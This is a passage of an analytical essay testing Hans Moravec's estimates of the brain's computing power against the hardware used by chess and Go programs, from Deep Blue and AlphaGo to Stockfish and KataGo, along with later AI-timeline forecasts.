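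Moravec would probably have accepted most values for the fraction of the brain's computing power needed to match people at chess. He put human ability at general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or one part in 100 trillion of his figure for the brain. He explained such gaps by saying that people are good at what long mattered for survival and bad at everything else. That would have explained a chess fraction of 1/30,000 just as well. His paper also praises EQP, a program that in 1996 proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, which is one two-millionth of a brain on his scale, but he drew no conclusion about the brain from that.

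A fraction above one would have been harder to explain, since nobody can use more than a whole brain. Even then, Moravec could have said that the program wasted most of its computing power.

Moravec added that "hardly anyone else" could reach Kasparov's efficiency, which creates a further difficulty. The Deep Blue team's planning rule was that each tenfold increase in speed adds 200 rating points. By that rule, a machine rated 800 points below Kasparov needs only a ten-thousandth of the computing power needed to match him, so a good club player at that level would be using 1/300,000 of a brain. The two players' brains are about the same size, so the fraction mostly reflects how much faster a chess machine must run to gain 800 points.

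#### Other estimates of the brain

Moravec's own estimate had also risen. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls estimating a trillion operations a second in the 1970s, 10 trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. The last increase came about because he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons.

Anders Sandberg, who joined Hanson in commenting on the 1998 paper, objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the brain have different structures. Scaling by neuron count would reduce the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, because the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small, but this calculation implies that it is too large. Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so volume is the better guide.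 He conceded that the retina might do more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain.

Sandberg also made an estimate based on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He assumed 10^14 links between groups of neurons, each carrying about 100 signals a second, and one instruction to handle each signal. That comes to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Recent estimates are no closer together. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15 operations a second, which Joe Carlsmith settled on in a 2020 survey of the evidence. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 and notes that the question has no canonical answer, because it depends on which events in the brain count as operations. The table treats one operation as one instruction, which is only roughly right:

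| Estimate of the brain | Million MIPS | Deep Blue as a share of a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 1 | 3 brains |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10 | 1/3 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 | 1/30 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 1,000 | 1/330 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10,000 | 1/3,300 |
| Top of the recent range | 100,000 | 1/33,000 |

Only the first row gives an impossible efficiency. The match can't help anyone choose among the other five, although they differ by a factor of 10,000.

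Moravec could have made a real prediction before the match. *Natural Language Processing* (1996), a conference paper on the complexity of language tasks, cites his earlier figures of 10,000 MIPS for grandmaster chess and 10 million MIPS for the brain, which put grandmaster chess at 1/1,000 of the brain's capacity. Kasparov was about 350 points above the grandmaster threshold. By the planning rule, that requires 56 times as much computing power, or about 560,000 MIPS. Deep Blue used roughly five times that amount, so the forecast would have been respectably close. But it would have been a forecast about chess programs, made without using the figure for the brain.

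### Converting chess chips to MIPS

The estimate of 3 million MIPS for Deep Blue is uncertain because its chips did not run ordinary instructions. Moravec assumed the equivalent of 16,000 instructions per position, while Hsu gave a figure of up to 40,000 in print and about 10,000 in a talk after the match. These figures put Deep Blue at between 2 million and 8 million MIPS, or between 1/50 and 1/12 of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. At the chips' theoretical peak speed, Hsu's higher figure gives 40 million MIPS, or two-fifths of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

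The conversion has a more basic problem. It measures how much computing power an ordinary computer would need to imitate Deep Blue, but a programmer who only wanted to beat Kasparov would not imitate it. An ordinary computer would run the chips' elaborate evaluation slowly, so its program would use a simpler one or search fewer positions. Moravec put Deep Blue's general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS, a three-thousandth of its power at chess.

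Sandberg doubted that MIPS could be used to compare very different systems, since the measure depends on the type of processor and the test program. Moravec answered that the standard tests usually agreed to within a factor of two. That may be true of ordinary computers running ordinary programs, but it doesn't help us compare them with chess chips or neurons.

### The same level with less hardware

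Later programs provide a better test because they ran on ordinary computers, so their speeds need no such conversion. In early 2003 Kasparov drew a six-game match with Deep Junior, a commercial program running on a computer with a peak speed of about 15 billion instructions a second, or 15,000 MIPS. By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov was applying about 1/6,700 of his brain's computing power to chess, compared with 1/30 six years earlier.

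One drawn match is weak evidence that Deep Junior was as strong as Deep Blue, but other players had noticed the same trend. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, used the program Fritz on a laptop to go through the 1997 games while preparing for his own match against a machine. He recalled being shocked that Fritz seemed to play better than Deep Blue.

Stockfish 8 takes the reasoning to its limit. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, it reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS:

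100,000,000 ÷ 68 ≈ 1.5 million

Kasparov would then have been using about one part in 1.5 million of his brain. That figure depends on how positions are converted to MIPS. If Stockfish must search 3,700 positions a second, and a Pentium searches about 20 positions a second for each MIPS, Stockfish needs 185 MIPS and the fraction is one in 540,000. Both fractions are thousands of times smaller than 1/30.

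Programmers found better ways to search and evaluate positions, which cut the computing power needed to match Kasparov by a factor of at least 16,000. His brain and the rules of chess had not changed, so the computing power a machine uses when it first beats the champion depends on the programs of the day as much as on the task. An even better program might need less than 68 MIPS, although Hippke expected diminishing returns on computers that slow.

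This doesn't show that Moravec's figure for the brain is wrong. A brain capable of 100 million MIPS may be very inefficient at chess, as it is at arithmetic. Matching a brain at one narrow task reveals little about how much computing the whole brain does.

### The same test in Go

In the 1998 commentary, Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, called speed "just one necessary condition" for intelligent machines and said they also needed the right structure. He thought this structure was relatively simple for chess but already much more complex for Go. If so, a machine with as much computing power as a brain might still not have played Go well without the right structure.

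AlphaGo's speed can be estimated from the size of its networks. In most layers of the policy network that played Fan Hui, each of the 361 points on the board received 192 new values, calculated from 192 old values at that point and each of its eight neighbours:

361 × 9 × 192 × 192 ≈ 120 million multiplications

The whole network needed about 1.4 billion multiplications and as many additions per position. At 5 milliseconds per position, one graphics processor did about 560 billion operations a second, and 176 of them did about 100 trillion. That is 100 million MIPS, which happens to equal Moravec's figure for the brain. The processors could do more when they handled several positions at once. If each had a peak of 5 trillion operations a second, typical for the time, the machine could reach up to nine times Moravec's figure.

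The machine that beat Lee Sedol was probably larger still. Google's first TPU could do at most 92 trillion simple operations a second, so 48 of them could have done about 4,400 trillion, or 44 times the brain estimate of 100 trillion. The program would have used only part of this capacity.

KataGo shows how far the requirement then fell. Its 2019 network needs about 17 billion operations per position. With 1,600 playouts per move, at which it beat Facebook's program, it is very probably stronger than Lee was, though no match has tested this. Playing one move a minute, it would need:

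1,600 × 17 billion ÷ 60 ≈ 450 billion operations a second

| Program | Trillion operations a second | Compared with Moravec's brain |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 100 to 900 | 1 to 9 times |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | Up to 4,400 | Up to 44 times |
| KataGo, one graphics chip at full speed | About 15 | 1/7 |
| KataGo, 1,600 playouts a minute | 0.45 | 1/220 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search, one move a minute | 0.0006 | 1/180,000 |

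The last row is for professional strength, not championship strength. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3055, compared with 2908 for Fan Hui, and it chose each move with a single calculation of about 34 billion operations. All of these figures are rough, and the peak-speed rows overstate how much computing the programs used. A network's operations are also simpler than many computer instructions. But these problems are too small to explain such a wide range.

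Moravec's reasoning gives an absurd result when applied to the first win in Go. If AlphaGo did as much computing as several brains, Lee must have used several brains' worth of computing to play almost as well. The natural explanation is that AlphaGo used more computing power than it needed, as KataGo's lower requirement suggests. But Deep Blue may have done the same, in which case the 1/30 figure does not measure Kasparov's efficiency.

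### Might first wins still come near brain scale?

A forecaster could accept all this and still use the brain as a rough guide to dates. The low hardware requirements came from programs written after the first win. The first program to succeed at a task tends to be inefficient, so it may need hardware closer to the scale of a brain. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imagined series of debates with forecasters, offers a version of this defence on Moravec's behalf. The argument is that human engineers are not so much worse than evolution that they should need more than 10 or 100 times the brain's computing power.

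The first wins in chess and Go fit brain-based estimates surprisingly well. Deep Blue had about 1/30 of the computing power of a human brain by Moravec's figure, and AlphaGo had between 1 and 44 times that of a brain. The full range spans a factor of about 1,300, or a little over ten doublings. If speed doubles every one to two years, a forecaster using the brain as a guide would have had a window of 10 to 20 years for each game. That window is wide, but in 1960 it would have been much better than most people's guesses.

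However, the agreement may have little to do with brains. Moravec noted that the most powerful supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, about the same as Deep Blue. IBM had built a machine near the limit of what was possible, so almost any task first mastered by such a machine in 1997 would have given a fraction near 1/30. Google could also assemble far more processors than earlier Go programmers. Two wins by large companies within twenty years were likely to involve similar amounts of computing power, whatever the brain's capacity. EQP, which had no such sponsor and ran on a 50 MIPS computer, falls far outside the range.

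The defence also assumes that once programmers have enough computing power, they can turn it into ability. Yudkowsky used Go to question a related assumption, that every two or three years better algorithms halve the computing power a task needs. He argued that if this were true, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. Nobody has tried this, but the sampling programs gained less and less from extra playouts, which in some capturing races made them play worse. Without the neural networks, hardware on the scale of several brains would probably not have been enough for professional-level play.

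### Who had the computers?

Moravec's forecast also rested on his claim that AI improves as researchers get faster machines. His chart *AI's Sudden Boil* shows chess programs rising far above typical AI programs in computing power. The power used by typical programs began to double every year only in 1990.

Chess therefore tests what happens when a field gets its computing power early. Moravec estimated that a typical AI program ran on a 500 MIPS computer in 1998. If that power doubled every year, it would have reached Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS in about 2010, so by this reckoning IBM's spending brought the win forward by about thirteen years. The actual gain over ordinary computers was closer to nine years, because better programs let personal computers reach Kasparov's level in about 2006.

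Hanson asked Moravec why, if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, we shouldn't dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI laboratories would make each remaining researcher's computer a hundred times more powerful, a gain of about seven years, but that the political fallout would cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the remaining researchers would still be better off, with ten times as much money each, because a tenth of the funding would be shared among a hundredth of the people.

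Moravec also knew from experience that pooled hardware can be hard to use. In 1992 he tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Communication delays limited the machine to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 for his desktop workstation. Chess suited large machines much better, because hundreds of chips could search separate parts of the tree with little communication.

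Moravec doubted that a few people could make all the discoveries because discovery takes luck, which he said depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model needed an estimate of how many trials a discovery takes and how the number of trials depends on people and machines. If there were no limit on how many people could usefully work at once, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap, then immediately hire millions of researchers.

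In chess, both men were partly right. As Hanson's question implied, a small team with an exceptional machine won years before anyone could have done so on a personal computer. But the ideas that cut the computing requirement from millions of MIPS to 68 came largely from programmers with ordinary computers, who made and tested many small changes.

### Did Moravec leave out training?

A common criticism of Moravec is that he counted the computing power needed to run a brain but not the power needed to train one. Yudkowsky's essay attributes this objection to two of the forecasters he is arguing against, and the character who speaks for him defends Moravec. The character argues that when Moravec published his first book on the subject in 1988, people wrote a chess program and then ran it, and he could not have known that AI would come to depend on enormous training runs.

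Yudkowsky's own objection is that nobody knows how much computing power AI requires at a given level of knowledge, only that the requirement falls as knowledge grows. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. The fall in the computing power required from Deep Blue to Stockfish supports him, since a forecaster in 1997 could have extended the hardware trend but had no similar trend to extend for what programmers would learn.

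The essay is less fair about Moravec's dates. It says he predicted human-level AI in about 2010, but that was when he expected a supercomputer to have enough power. One commenter on the essay cites a heading in the 1988 book that forecasts human equivalence in 40 years, or by 2028. Moravec also wrote in 2004 that in the book he had expected a $10,000 computer to have enough power by 2020 or 2030.

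In 1998 Moravec expected manufacturers to train programs on central computers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the machine inside a robot, and then copy the results into every robot. The ratio for Go was close to this, at 1,250, since AlphaZero trained on 5,000 TPUs and played on four. Under his plan, training need not delay the date he forecast, because a company could rent or build a supercomputer for the training while its customers ran the finished program on a $1,000 machine. His forecast would then depend on whether somebody would pay for the supercomputer, as it had in chess.

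Brain-based forecasts that included the computation needed for training were not reliable either. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network comparable to a human brain. Her central estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was about 2050. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits her forecast with anticipating the AI boom but says that date is no longer plausible, because most people in the debate now expect human-level AI sooner.
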